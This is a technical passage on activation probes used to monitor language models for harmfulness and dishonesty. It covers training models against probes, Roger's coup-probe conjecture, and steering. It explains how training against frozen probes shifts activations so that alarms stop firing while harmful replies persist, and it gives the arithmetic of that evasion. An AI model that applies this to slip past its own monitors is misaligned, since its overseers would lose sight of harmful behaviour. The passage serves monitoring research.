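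This ranking failure is closer to a causal failure, but only in the sense that the probes apparently rely on alarming wording, which is not what makes a request harmful. Steering and erasure tests might not expose the fault, because the model may use the same misleading cue, as in the earlier example of violent wording. Training the probes on many harmless requests that sound harmful, from several sources, seems a more direct remedy than choosing the probe with the strongest causal effect.

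### Training the model against the probe

A developer who has a probe for harmful replies may be tempted to train the model until the probe stops firing. The danger is that the score falls and the behaviour stays. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) tests this with probes as the only signal for improving behaviour. At each step the model writes replies, and the researchers adjust its weights to reduce

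$$\operatorname*{avg}_{t}\ \sum_k \max\bigl(0,\ 1 + z_k(h_t)\bigr) + \beta\, L_{\text{KL}},$$

where $z_k(h_t)$ is the score of probe $k$ at token $t$, with positive scores meaning harmful. The second term penalises the model for drifting from its original answers to ordinary requests.

For a single linear probe, the first term pushes every activation that scores above −1 back along $w$, regardless of the text. Training can lower the score by changing the behaviour or by only shifting the activations. Suppose harmful replies average a score of 2 and harmless ones −2, with the threshold at zero. If training lowers every score by 4, harmful replies average −2 and most no longer trigger the alarm, although they still score 4 higher on average than harmless ones.

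This could happen even if the probe had causal fidelity at the start of training. If later layers use the probe's direction, the shift would at first disturb the model's output, but those layers are also being trained and could learn to compensate for a constant shift.

The study compared linear probes with non-linear ones, which first pass the activation through a small neural-network layer. It also compared single probes with groups of 16 that raise an alarm if any member does. For harmfulness, the researchers used two models that comply with harmful requests: Mistral 7B Instruct and a version of Llama 3 8B with its refusal direction removed. For honesty, they used Qwen3-14B.

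With frozen probes, the penalty fell to zero but the models kept giving harmful replies. Their score on StrongREJECT, which rates from 0 to 1 how much harmful help a reply gives, stayed above 0.40 for every type of probe. For the single linear probe, the researchers traced this to a shift like the one in the example. Harmful and harmless activations had moved together across the fixed threshold but remained separable.

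The results improved when the researchers refitted the probes after every update to the model. Harmfulness fell substantially, with little loss on tests of general ability. Honesty on the MASK benchmark rose from 0.47 to 0.63 with a single linear probe, 0.70 with 16 non-linear probes and 0.75 with 16 linear ones. By the end of training, the refitted linear probe for harmfulness had rotated by as much as 90° from its starting direction.

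The models trained against harmfulness probes were safer, but they explicitly refused at most 1% of harmful requests. Instead, they often reinterpreted the request. Llama, for example, gave a fajita recipe when asked about making a bomb. Many replies, particularly from Mistral, were garbled. The honesty-trained model stayed coherent and tended to challenge false premises.

The researchers then checked whether a developer could still monitor the trained models. New linear probes reached an AUROC of 0.85 to 0.90 for harmfulness and 0.98 to 0.99 for dishonesty, almost the same as on the original models. But the main test used replies from existing datasets, so it shows that the trained models still represent harm and dishonesty in text they read, not that a probe would catch the harmful replies they still write. On MASK, new dishonesty probes reached only 0.69 to 0.72, though probes on the original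 models had done little better, at 0.73.

Refitting made the difference, and it requires labelled examples. The researchers had 750 harmful replies to fit their harmfulness probes, but a developer worried about sabotage would have only artificial examples.

### Roger's conjecture

There is one argument that causal fidelity itself could protect a probe. In Redwood Research's proposal for coup probes, Roger suggested building a probe on information that the model needs to produce the harmful behaviour. Anything that hid this information from the probe would also hide it from the model's later layers and damage its ability to misbehave. An attempt to fool the probe would then succeed only when the model was unlikely to carry out the behaviour anyway.

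Roger suggested this as future work, and there appears to be no published test of it. The frozen probes in the training study are not a fair test, because nobody had shown that the models needed the information those probes read. In Roger's own small experiment, inputs that fooled one probe also fooled probes with other regularisation strengths, so it provides no evidence that regularisation helps.

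The constant shift also exposes a gap in the argument. Replacing every activation $h$ with $h - cw$ lowers all the scores but leaves the mean difference as it was:

$$(\mu_+ - cw) - (\mu_- - cw) = \mu_+ - \mu_-.$$

Later layers can still use the information, but the probe no longer triggers an alarm. A developer would therefore need to keep resetting the threshold on harmless text, even if the probe read exactly what the model needs. The conjecture is more plausible for a model whose weights stay fixed, because its later layers can't adapt.

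A proper test would start with several probes that are equally accurate but differ in how much erasing their directions impairs the behaviour. The researcher would train the model against each probe, resetting the thresholds throughout training. If Roger is right, the model should lose more of its ability to misbehave when the probe reads information the model needs in order to misbehave.

### Steering and explanation

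Causal fidelity is essential when a developer uses a probe's direction to change the model, because the effect of steering depends on how later layers respond to the altered activation. Recordings of the unaltered model may not be enough to predict that response. They can be enough to evaluate a probe used only as an alarm, since its error rates depend only on its scores and the labels.

Suppose two coordinates always have the same value in each of two models. The first model uses the first coordinate to decide whether to refuse, and the second model uses the second. A probe that reads the first coordinate has the same AUROC on both models, however many labelled examples the developer collects. The developer can tell the models apart by adding to the first coordinate, which changes only the first model's behaviour.

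Real activations are rarely so extreme, but the directions Sadeghi and Becker found best for reading a model were usually not the best for steering it. Zou's complaint that ordinary probes are ineffective for controlling a model therefore matters for steering, though not for a probe that only raises an alarm.

For example, a developer might automatically steer the model along the probe's direction when an alarm fires, instead of sending the conversation for review. Every false alarm would then alter a harmless conversation. The developer would need to check that steering stops the behaviour in flagged cases, that equally strong steering in random directions does not, and that harmless conversations remain usable when steered. The developer would have reason to repeat these checks after updating the model, because changes to later layers can alter the effect of steering even if the probe still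 ranks conversations as well as before.

Interventions are also needed to use a probe as evidence of how a model works. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates*, trained probes to separate harmful from harmless prompts in six chat models, then kept the probes fixed while further training removed the models' refusals. The probes still had AUROCs of 0.75 to 0.995, so what they detected was evidently not enough to make the models refuse. Probes also reached 0.91 to 0.94 on three base models without safety training, compared with 0.95 to 0.98 on the chat models built from them. A high AUROC in a chat model is therefore poor evidence that safety training taught the model to recognise harm, or that the model refuses because of what the probe detects.

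A researcher who claims that a model uses a direction has to check whether the behaviour depends on it, usually by erasing it. The study of training against probes includes one such experiment. Erasing the refusal direction from the ordinary Llama 3 8B chat model raised its harmfulness score from 0.09 to 0.76, but the same procedure raised the scores of models trained against refitted probes by at most 0.07. This is good evidence that those models' safer behaviour does not depend on the usual refusal direction. We still don't know whether it depends on the directions their probes read, because the researchers did not report erasing those.
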